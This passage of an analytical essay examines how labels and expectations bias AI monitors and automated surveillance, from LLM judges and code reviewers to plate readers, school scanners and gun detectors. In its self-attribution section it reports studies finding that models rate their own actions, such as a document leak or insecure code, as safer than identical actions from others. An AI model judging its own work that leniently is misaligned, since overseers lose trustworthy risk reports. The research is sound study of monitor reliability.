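The kind of error that makes a model miscount legs can also make a harmless scene look dangerous. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko in which models captioned AI-generated scenes related to crime. When the picture showed a Black man, the captions were more likely to mention violence or a weapon that wasn't there. A researcher can audit associations like these by changing the person or the background while keeping the act the same.

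Details supplied with the case, such as a name, a job title or another monitor's verdict, are the easiest to audit because the researcher only has to change a line of text.

### Calling the police over a home video

Jain and colleagues tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 928 Ring clips from 2019, each showing one person, recorded in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Paid annotators judged that 39% of the clips showed a theft or break-in and that the rest showed someone waiting at the door, leaving or talking to the resident. The researchers gave the models up to ten still frames from each clip and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called.

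The models almost never answered that a crime was happening. Gemini never did, and Claude did in about 12% of its answers. They recommended calling the police much more often. These figures are now history, since developers have long since replaced all three models:

| Share of answers that recommended calling the police | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crime on film | 12% | 39% | 43% |
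| Crime on film, mostly white neighbourhood | 35% | 65% | 48% |
| Crime on film, other neighbourhoods | 42% | 52% | 45% |

GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about 81% of the time, so its figures come from only 257 clips. The difference between neighbourhoods in those figures could easily be due to chance.

Claude's recommendation was almost unrelated to whether the film showed a crime. Outside mostly white neighbourhoods, its likelihood ratio was 1.01, meaning that Claude was about as likely to make the recommendation when there was no crime as when there was one. Gemini's ratio was about 1.5 overall. If one visitor in 1,000 were a thief, a monitor as accurate as Gemini would raise about 385 false alarms per 1,000 visitors and miss four thieves in ten. Ordinary visitors would probably set off fewer false alarms, because the clips tested were ones that somebody had thought worth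 posting.

The question a model is asked can affect how it describes what it sees. When GPT-4 was asked about a crime in a clip of a person at a front door, it answered no and described someone standing near the door and reading some papers. When asked about calling the police, it answered yes and described someone "suspiciously lingering" and looking through what seemed to be another person's mail. These answers can be consistent, because people can reasonably call the police without being sure of a crime. But the description should not have changed, because the frames were the same. The two judges in the Jackson case differed in much the same way over whether the men were sitting or dawdling.

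The models were not told where the clips came from. GPT-4 was still 31 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police in an all-white neighbourhood than in one with no white residents, after allowing for the activity, the time of day, and the person's sex and skin tone. The difference was 16 points for Gemini and 9 for Claude, though Claude's could be due to chance. Darker skin did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police.

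This comparison does not hold the act constant, since two clips that both count as theft may show quite different thefts. Gemini's unadjusted figures for crimes also show the opposite pattern. GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers and high-visibility vests more often in white neighbourhoods, but it may have been relying on a stereotype, or more of the people filmed there may have been wearing vests. Researchers could test whether the setting matters by editing the same person and movements onto different doorsteps. Jain and colleagues doubt that anyone could change only the racial character of a street, because it is correlated with income and house prices, so this test might not isolate the effect of race.

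### Asking who looks suspicious

A photograph of a face shows no act, so any suspicion it arouses must come from an expectation. In *FairLens* (September 2026), Khazaie, Radwan and Raza showed eight vision models 1,505 photographs of real faces. Nine multiple-choice questions concerned law and security, including whether the person looked suspicious in a public place. For eight of them, the only sound answer was "cannot tell". The ninth asked whether there was an object that could pass for a weapon, and the correct answer was no.

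OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the sound answer to 86% of these questions, Ovis2.5 to 84%, Qwen2.5-VL to 83%, InternVL3 to 79%, CogVLM to 69%, Qwen3-VL to 46%, LLaVA-1.6 to 26% and Llama 3.2-Vision to 7%. Every model except GPT-5.2 is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and some date from 2024, so the weakest scores are not representative of the leading models of late 2026.

Saying that a person does or does not look suspicious counts as unsound either way, since a face is no better evidence of innocence than of guilt. A low score therefore does not mean that a model called nearly everyone suspicious. Khazaie and colleagues also compared how often each group received unfavourable answers. On the legal questions, the average gap was about two percentage points by race or sex and about one by age.

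Small gaps like these can mislead in both directions. Overall, Llama 3.2-Vision gave a definite answer to 99% of the questions about a person's role or status that a face could not settle, and the rate was nearly the same for every group. A monitor that behaved this way would pass a test of equal treatment while judging everyone without evidence. InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers to health questions about 0.9% of the time for Black faces and 0.1% for Asian ones, which is a gap of less than one percentage point but a ratio of nine to one. That ratio is unreliable because 0.1% is only about one answer, and Khazaie and colleagues report no significance tests.

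The models also answered questions in their own words, and another model flagged answers that showed bias about appearance. It flagged 2.5% of GPT-5.2's legal answers and 25% of CogVLM's. However, some questions asked what a security officer might *wrongly* find worrying about the person, so a model could look biased just for answering the question as asked.

### Naming the source of a statement

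The home videos showed real conduct but varied in many ways at once. Audits that change only a label give clearer evidence about cause, although most use written material instead of video.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral). The models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no source given and nine times with the statement attributed to different sources, such as "a person from China" or a named AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

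When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. This is not very surprising, because the models were judging text written by similar models. When the text was attributed to a person from China, all four models agreed with it less. Deepseek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, dropped by 6 points across all topics. On international politics it dropped by 24 points, Grok 2 by 14 and o3-mini by 3. Mistral's drop of 5 points was not statistically significant.

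Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the government's position. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the source was American, on the grounds that the proposal did not fit the American system. Naming a source could also raise agreement. On the war in Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements from Chinese people than with statements with no source given, and slightly less with statements from Americans.

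Germani and Spitale attribute this to learned associations between countries and opinions, or to later training that rewarded models for following official positions on sensitive topics. Nationality is some evidence of what a person is likely to believe, so it would help in guessing whether a Chinese author wrote the statement. But the models were judging the statement itself, and the author's nationality is hardly evidence of whether it is right. If anything, a statement that contradicts the author's own government deserves more trust, because the author usually has less to gain from making it.

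### "Your own" and "another model's"

Developers often have a model check its own work or that of a copy. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026), ten models each chose 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a setting, from a list of 200, then rated each other's choices from 1 to 7. The models wrote no prose, so a judge could not recognise another model by its writing style.

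Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own choices a higher average score than others' choices, and Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's choices highly, so those choices were probably just good. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, they found no overall preference for a model's own choices.

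A preference returned when the researchers labelled the same set of ingredients as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, regardless of who had chosen it. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points. The largest shift on any one quality was about a third of a standard deviation, which is larger than the usual effect of race in the shooter task but far smaller than the gap in Duncan's experiment.

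All ten models scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, but they differed in which label changed their scores. Compared with its unlabelled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores for its own work by 0.28 and lowered them almost not at all for another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered scores for another model's work by 0.34 and didn't raise them for its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6, Mistral Large 3 and the two Qwen models raised scores for their own work and lowered them for another model's, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly raised scores for its own. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more for another model's work.

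When the same ten models judged research proposals on a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

A model can also treat an action as its own without being told that it is. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The models wrote code or took actions such as sending email, then rated how correct or risky these were. They rated the same action both as a follow-up in the original conversation and in a new conversation where a user presented it.

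Models generally rated actions as safer and more correct in the follow-up. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change with a security flaw. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and at 0 in the follow-up. Shifts this large in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

The models also became worse at telling good work from bad. In one coding test, a working solution had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a failing one when the model rated them in a fresh conversation. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated its earlier solution, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the solution in a single reply. By the usual formula, the fall from 99% to 89% roughly halves sensitivity. Most of the extra marks went to failing solutions.

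A model that scores work higher because it wrote it seems to be counting its own judgement twice, since it already used that judgement to decide what to write. An author may know things that a reviewer does not, such as the reason for an odd line of code, and this could justify some extra confidence. But useful inside knowledge should also have made the ratings more accurate.

Khullar and colleagues found that a plain statement of who wrote the code had little effect, typically within 5% of their scale. This is closer than it seems to the results on story ingredients, where Chae and colleagues found a shift of about 7% of their scale. Whether code is insecure is also less a matter of opinion than what makes a good story.

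### A contributor's standing

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 pieces of code with a known security flaw and 435 matching pieces without it. The study, from June, attributed every piece once to a principal security engineer and once to a newly hired junior developer. The table gives the change, in percentage points, when the author was the junior developer:

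| Model | Flawed code flagged | Sound code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | +24 | +25 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +22 | +23 |
| Llama 3.3 | +18 | +18 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +13 | +13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 | −6 |

Claude's change on flawed code was not statistically significant. For most of the open models, the gap came mainly from leniency towards the expert, and they treated the junior developer's code much like unsigned code.

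In another version, the code's author was described as either a regular contributor known for efficient code or a newcomer whose last contribution had been rejected as inefficient. Neither description mentioned security, but Llama 3.3 flagged the flawed code 46 percentage points more often when it came from the newcomer. That shift is at least 1.2 standard deviations, nearly as large as Duncan's. The three commercial models showed no significant change on this code.

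Correct detections and false alarms rose together, so the label changed the models' threshold for reporting flaws, not their ability to find them. Shahriar and colleagues regard this as a sign of bias, because a closer look at correct code should find nothing wrong. But both figures would also rise if the models properly applied an accurate base rate for beginners' mistakes.

The reasons the models gave are better evidence of error, because an expectation can justify a closer look or a lower threshold for flagging, but not reporting a fault that isn't in the code. GPT-5.2 flagged nine flawed pieces of code only when told that the security expert had written them. It correctly named the flaw in two, was partly right about two and gave a wrong reason for the other five.

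These models also got little information from the code itself. Half of the code in the collection was sound, and so was about half of the code they flagged, so their verdicts had likelihood ratios close to one. With so little evidence from the code, labels could have a large effect. As in the experiments with people, labels had less effect in clear cases. Their effect averaged 9 points for flaws with an obvious pattern and 17 points for flaws that require following a program's logic.

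### What happened when researchers tried remedies

Hiding the source or author from the judge has the best record of reducing bias. When no source was named, the four models in Germani and Spitale's study largely agreed with one another. Without authorship labels, the models that judged stories showed no overall preference for stories they had written themselves. Khullar and colleagues found that copying the action into a fresh conversation removed most of the leniency. Chae and colleagues leave open whether hiding authorship always works, because a judge may be able to infer it from style or other clues.

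Deleting a line of text does not remove expectations prompted by a picture. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered images, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the backgrounds had been prompting the familiar answer. A monitor could judge a man trying a car door with the houses behind him hidden, but it would need to see the setting to judge a man on a roof, because whether he should be there depends on whose roof it is.

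More reasoning has not reliably helped. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before answering and found that more reasoning did not consistently make it less lenient. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined.

Asking a model to justify its verdict can make it harsher. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked GPT-4o whether programs met their specifications. It wrongly rejected 43 of 164 correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 120 when the prompt also told it to explain and repair any fault. The number of faulty programs it accepted fell from four to none, so the longer prompt prevented four mistakes but added 77. The same change raised wrong rejections from 26% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 26% to 34% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mistral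 Small 3.1 wrongly rejected slightly fewer correct programs when asked only for an explanation.

That study did not vary any labels. Its models gave their verdict before their explanation, so it does not show that reasoning before judging is harmful. A request to repair faults implies that there are faults to find, so it may work like an interviewer's question that presumes guilt.

Telling models to ignore the label gave mixed results. When Shahriar and colleagues instructed models to disregard the information surrounding the code, this clearly helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a more specific instruction usually worked better than a general one. The open models remained substantially affected, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly more affected. Students who were told that Arab and Western faces were equally likely to be enemies had similar trouble acting on that information. Khazaie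 and colleagues suggest instructions and training that encourage models to answer "cannot tell", but they have not tested either.

### When a label should count

A monitor still needs some information about the actor. If an AI agent deletes a folder, for example, the monitor should be told whether the owner asked for that, because whether the deletion is harmless depends partly on permission. A contributor's record should also count for more than a job title, especially an unverified one.

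A monitor should use a label only if it is relevant to the question the monitor has to answer. An author's experience may be relevant to whether code contains mistakes, but an author's nationality is not relevant to whether an argument is sound. The monitor also needs a reasonably accurate base rate. A model that has absorbed the idea that juniors write bad code may badly misjudge how often juniors at a particular company make mistakes. Even when a group's base rate is accurate, using it may be illegal or unfair.

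An earlier verdict on the same act is often the most informative label, but also the easiest to count twice. The code author's standing hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts. But the model flagged 28 percentage points more of the flawed code, and 32 points more of the sound code, when told that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when told it had marked the code safe. Treating the model's verdict as independent confirmation of that analysis therefore partly counts the analysis again.

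A model and the person who reads its report can also both count the same label. Suppose that 10% of newcomers' contributions contain a security flaw, compared with 5% of regular contributors', and that a model finds something in a newcomer's code that is three times as likely in flawed code as in sound code. The odds of a flaw rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. For a regular contributor, the same finding would give about 14%. A model that reports 25% has used the label correctly, but a reviewer who thinks the figure comes from the code alone may see the newcomer's name, double the odds again and arrive at 40%. To prevent this, the model could report only what it found in the code and leave the reviewer to allow for the author, or it could include the author and say so, so that the reviewer doesn't adjust for it again.

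## Monitoring systems in use

Automated monitors can watch every car on a motorway or every file on a school's computers, and almost everything they record is innocent. Suppose that 100 drivers in a million are smugglers, and that software flags 90% of the smugglers and only 1% of the other drivers:

| | Smugglers | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

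Of the 10,089 flagged drivers, 0.9% are smugglers. The alert is strong evidence, because a smuggler is 90 times as likely as an innocent driver to set it off, but smugglers are so rare that nearly all alerts are false alarms. For half of the flagged drivers to be smugglers, the software would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent driver in 11,000.

Suppose an officer stops a flagged driver who seems nervous, and smugglers are 1.5 times as likely as other drivers to seem nervous. The chance that this driver is a smuggler rises to about 1.3%. But an officer who hears that the system catches 90% of smugglers may think that 90% of flagged drivers are smugglers, and the same nervousness then raises his estimate to 93%. He may also forget that police cars make honest people nervous. If he assumes that smugglers are five times as likely as other drivers to seem nervous, his estimate rises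 to 98%. The alert has then raised his suspicion both directly and by changing how he interprets the driver's nervousness.

On average, he would have to stop 112 flagged drivers to find one smuggler. Experience should therefore correct him, as long as someone counts the stops where he finds nothing.

### Suspicious routes

Licence-plate readers are cameras that record each passing car's plate, location and time. Police have long used them to find stolen cars and known suspects. The cameras sometimes misread plates. *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (Institute for Justice, 2026) describes a case in which Arkansas officers detained a couple at gunpoint after a misreading, with their six-week-old baby in the back seat. An officer can catch this mistake by comparing the car's plate with the wanted one. This check doesn't help when an alert flags a car's route as suspicious,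 because the driver did take that route.

In the Associated Press article *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) reported that the US Border Patrol uses plate readers to pick out drivers by where they have been. The agency's signs of smuggling include using back roads, driving a rental car and making a short trip to the border region. The reporters could not find out how the software defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. In what officers call "whisper stops", agents pass tips to local police, who look for a minor offence, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener, as a reason to pull the driver over.

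In March 2022 Alek Schott, who sells oilfield equipment, drove from the Houston area to South Texas on business. He met a businesswoman at a hotel, took her to a product demonstration, dropped her off and started for home. According to STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver's Rights* (2026), an intelligence source called the trip a "one-day turnaround", a pattern that some officers associate with trafficking, and mentioned the woman and the hotel. Both a trafficker and anyone with a customer near the border might make the same trip.

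The tip reached a sheriff's deputy, Joel Babb, through a WhatsApp group. Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* reports that Babb knew its source only as "Kiki", so he had little means of judging how that person had reached their conclusion. Babb stopped Schott for drifting over the line at the road's edge, but Schott's dashboard camera showed that he had stayed in his lane. Deputies held him for 76 minutes, searched his truck and found nothing illegal. In September 2026 a federal jury found that the county had violated his rights and awarded him the $76 he had asked for. The county's lawyer said it would file further motions and consider an appeal.

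An alert can also change how officers interpret what they find. Tau and Burke report that Texas police stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a small delivery company, in February 2025 at the Border Patrol's request. The officers found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars. His employer said the money came from customers in Latino communities who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges.

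In October 2026 Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published an account of further stops. Grace Knowles was driving from Virginia to Florida in September 2025 when an officer pulled her over for spending too long in the left lane. Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive* summarises her account. The officer asked her to prove that she had recently been to New Orleans, because the system had no record of her car there. She found a museum pamphlet. He then said he was an FBI agent and that her travel patterns had triggered an alert. A missing record is weak evidence of a lie if the cameras miss many of the cars that visit a city. The ACLU has not identified the software, and the account of the stop comes only from Knowles.

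Laperruque (2026) reports in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that Stanley also lists stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. In the Wisconsin case, police searched a man's car partly because plate records showed that he often drove to Michigan, where cannabis is legal. According to Pplware's *Como redes de câmaras inteligentes já ajudam a polícia a identificar condutores*, he also faced charges of domestic violence and breaching bail, so police knew about more than his trips. In Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over*, Stanley predicts that these systems will catch far more innocent people than wrongdoers. The arithmetic supports his prediction for any crime as rare as smuggling in the example above.

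### The case for route alerts

The Border Patrol's parent agency told Tau and Burke that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict policies and the law govern their use. It would not give details, citing national security. The Manhattan Institute's *Automatic License Plate Readers* argues that the best available evidence suggests the cameras reduce crime, and proposes logs, audits and limits on keeping data as alternatives to a ban. But plate readers could reduce crime just by helping police find stolen cars, so a reduction in crime is not evidence that an unusual route identifies a criminal.

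Route alerts sometimes lead police to criminals. In March 2022 police in Westchester County, New York, arrested David Zayas, a drug trafficker, after software from the company Rekor flagged his driving patterns. DailyAI, retelling a story first reported by *Forbes*, says his driving would not otherwise have attracted attention. The county's 480 cameras were scanning about 16 million plates a week, so one arrest is weak evidence of the software's accuracy unless we know how many other drivers it flagged.

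Nobody has published that figure for the Border Patrol's programme, and the former officials who spoke to Tau and Burke disagreed. One said he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. Another, from a different part of the border, knew of no successful stop based solely on plate patterns. Among the million drivers in the example, an 85% success rate would mean the software flagged only about 16 innocent people. The first official was more likely describing alerts he had already sifted or combined with other information.

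After searching Schott's truck, Babb remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". That would be a hit rate of about 10%, but it was an offhand comment about searches, and many drivers who are stopped never have their cars searched. Hoodline's *I-35 Bust Bonanza Between Dallas and Austin Raises Eyebrows* (2026) summarises a *Houston Chronicle* analysis in which several Texas agencies reported finding contraband in two thirds to three quarters of their searches, though academics quoted there doubt the records.

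Whisper stops make it hard to collect better figures. If an officer records only the air freshener as the reason for a stop, neither researchers nor the agency using the software can tell which stops began with an alert.

### Flagged homework

Gaggle, a company that scans what pupils write and store on school accounts, sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. Lurye (2025) analysed the records for the AP in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* and found that school officials had judged almost two thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework. One student triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

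If about one alert in three concerned a real issue, Gaggle was far more accurate than the imaginary smuggling detector. It was also much more selective than Lawrence's existing keyword filter. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports that in the first weeks the old filter produced 546,572 detections, while Gaggle produced 408, of which 188 became alerts. But a "real issue" may be minor. About 95% of those 188 alerts were in the non-urgent category "Questionable Content", and only nine were urgent.

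The district's superintendent believed that some of the early alerts had saved lives. If he was right, a school could reasonably accept many false alarms, as long as each one led only to a quiet conversation. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects on its website (EFF) that the company designed this measure of lives saved itself. A school that helps a pupil after an alert can't observe what the pupil would have done without it.

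An alert from monitoring software can lead to a pupil's arrest or involuntary hospitalisation. In August 2023 a 13-year-old in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican, made an offensive joke in a school chat about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says that officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, which left little opportunity to consider whether she was joking. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment". In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which the authorities had a pupil hospitalised for an involuntary examination.

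Lurye found that companies keep their false alert rates private, so outsiders depend on schools to record and release them. Nine current and former Lawrence students sued the district in August 2025 over the monitoring. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that the district has since switched to another company, ManagedMethods. A judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for waiting months to release public records. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

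### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with three friends and a bag of crisps. The school's cameras ran software from a company called Omnilert that looks for guns. It flagged the image of Allen with 90% confidence, according to the students' later lawsuit, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Omnilert's own staff looked at the image and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the times below, and the lawsuit gives the time of dispatch:

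| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The alert went out |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police sent officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

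Officers, many with their guns drawn, made the four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

Press accounts disagree about why the cancellation didn't prevent this. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the district's timeline. The mistake may come from the principal's letter to parents, which WMAR-2 News printed. It said the safety department cancelled the alert "after confirming there was no weapon". A reader could think the police search confirmed this, but the department had confirmed it by looking at the image.

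The plaintiffs allege that the principal "overrode" the cancellation, according to the same station's later report, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. Maryland's Inspector General for Education had reached a different conclusion, according to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*. The principal had opened the alert on a phone, paused the video and enlarged the picture, and she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The inspector general thought that zooming in could make someone overlook the cancellation message, so the principal may have missed other people's judgement of the image because she was examining it closely.

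The alert went to fifteen people, ten of them from the police department, but by the time the officers arrived it had become a report of a man with a weapon. The lawsuit says the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. Paul Taylor's simulator experiment showed how dangerous a false report of a gun can be. Omnilert now says "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

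A confidence score describes how well an image matches what the software has learned about guns. It need not take into account how rarely pupils carry one, so a score of 90% doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of a gun. The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% needed the police. The students' lawyer says that the county gets twelve false alerts a day. Spread over the district's roughly 7,000 cameras, that is one per camera about every nineteen months, so each camera rarely raises a false alert even though almost all the alerts are false.

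The inspector general found no bias in the software because it does not use race and responds only to objects. But the captioning errors that Fraser and Kiritchenko found suggest that a model can be worse at recognising a harmless object in a dark-skinned hand even without any information labelled "race". Testing for this would require filming people of different skin tones holding the same bag at the same angle. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called anyone about white pupils, which no test of the software could answer.

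Omnilert argues that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and its software has missed one. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes a shooting in January 2025 at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old killed another pupil and himself. The school used Omnilert, but the gun was never in view of a camera running the software. There is little or no evidence that such systems have prevented a school shooting.

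### Gunshot alerts and the people nearby

Alerts can also make officers suspicious of people the monitor never flagged. Chicago used a network of microphones called ShotSpotter to locate suspected gunfire. In August 2021 the city's Office of Inspector General examined about 50,000 alerts from the previous year and a half and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of them. It also found reports in which some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as a reason for stopping someone there or patting them down.

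These officers used a machine's output as a prior expectation about a place, much as New York officers used the "high crime area" box. A street with many real shootings is more dangerous than most, so the alerts could be somewhat informative. But their number also depends on where the city installed microphones and how often fireworks set them off, and officers cannot tell from it what the person on the pavement has done. The inspector general's examples show that officers reasoned this way, but not how often.

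ShotSpotter's makers said the system was 97% accurate. That figure relied on police customers to report errors, so an alert that nobody followed up counted as correct. The 9% figure errs in the other direction, because people can fire a gun without leaving a casing or a witness. An officer could not use either figure to work out how much a month of alerts should add to suspicion of a particular passer-by. Chicago stopped using the system in 2024.

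### Deferring to the software

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people use automated advice in a simulated cockpit. Students watched a set of gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

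Experts also follow wrong suggestions from automated systems, though less often if they have long experience. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

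In experiments published in 2023, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants in the Netherlands the same advice, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In one experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. This pattern did not appear in a further experiment with 1,345 civil servants. However, that experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against parents claiming childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

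At Kenwood, three people rejected a 90% score within two minutes. They could see the image and it was their job to check it, whereas officers often can't see the evidence behind a score and aren't assigned to check it. Laperruque cites a US immigration officer who testified that his unit had used software to choose where to carry out a raid. The software rates how likely people are to be at an address. The officer did not know what data the ratings came from, so he had no way to notice a bad rating.

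Laperruque also quotes a Chicago police training slide on facial recognition: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." An officer who followed that advice would grow more suspicious of a suspect after a match but no less suspicious after a failure to match, much like the guard who grew more suspicious whatever the man on the screen did. If the photograph is poor, a failure to match may be weak evidence of innocence, but then a match is also weak evidence of guilt.

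### Patrols that produce their own records

An expectation about a place can also determine what the records later show. Suppose that two districts have equal amounts of crime, but last year's records contain 12 offences in one and 10 in the other. Every day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and every second day the patrol records a new one. After 100 days the records show 62 offences in the first district and still 10 in the second. The records seem to confirm that the first district has more crime, but they would have seemed to confirm the opposite if the starting figures had been reversed.

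In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this kind of feedback loop by running a published crime-forecasting algorithm on drug offences that police in Oakland, California, had recorded in 2010. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although a national survey suggested that both groups used drugs about equally often. When the researchers added 20% more recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, its forecasts for those places rose further. ACLU of Colorado (2025) cites research on drug-arrest data to show how predictive policing works, but in Lum and Isaac's study no patrol followed the forecasts.

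In a 2018 model by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, police divide patrols between two districts in proportion to recorded crime, which is gentler than sending every patrol to one of them. Even so, nothing tends to correct an accidental imbalance in the records when the districts have equal crime, and a district with slightly more crime eventually gets almost all the patrols. Ensign's team proposed giving each discovery less weight the more likely police were to be there. If nine patrols go to the first district for every one that goes to the second, an offence found in the second should count nine times as much. This works only if police keep sending some patrols to both.

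Makers of forecasting software objected that their products used crimes that victims report, such as burglary, rather than drug arrests. This is a good reason not to apply the Oakland result to every system, because a burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is near. Ensign and colleagues found that adding residents' reports weakens the loop but doesn't remove it if the system also counts crimes that patrols discover. Victims' reports are also biased. In 2021 Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues simulated a system for Bogotá that used only these reports, and it failed to flag some dangerous districts where victims were less likely to go to the police.

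In the best field test, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues randomly assigned the days on which Los Angeles police patrolled places chosen by an algorithm or by human analysts. They reported in 2018 that the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Two of the researchers had helped to found the company that sold the algorithm. More importantly, the analysts and the software used similar records, so the experiment could not detect a bias that both shared. It was also not designed to measure the effects of years of feedback.

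A loop can form around a type of driver as easily as around a district. If police mostly search drivers who make quick trips to the border, most of the smugglers they catch will be such drivers, and software trained on those arrests will flag more of them. Smugglers who stay for a week will hardly appear in the data. The Border Patrol could check its alerts at official crossings, where officers may search a car without suspicion. The officers would have to search both flagged and randomly chosen cars without knowing which were which, as in a fair test of the airport programme SPOT.
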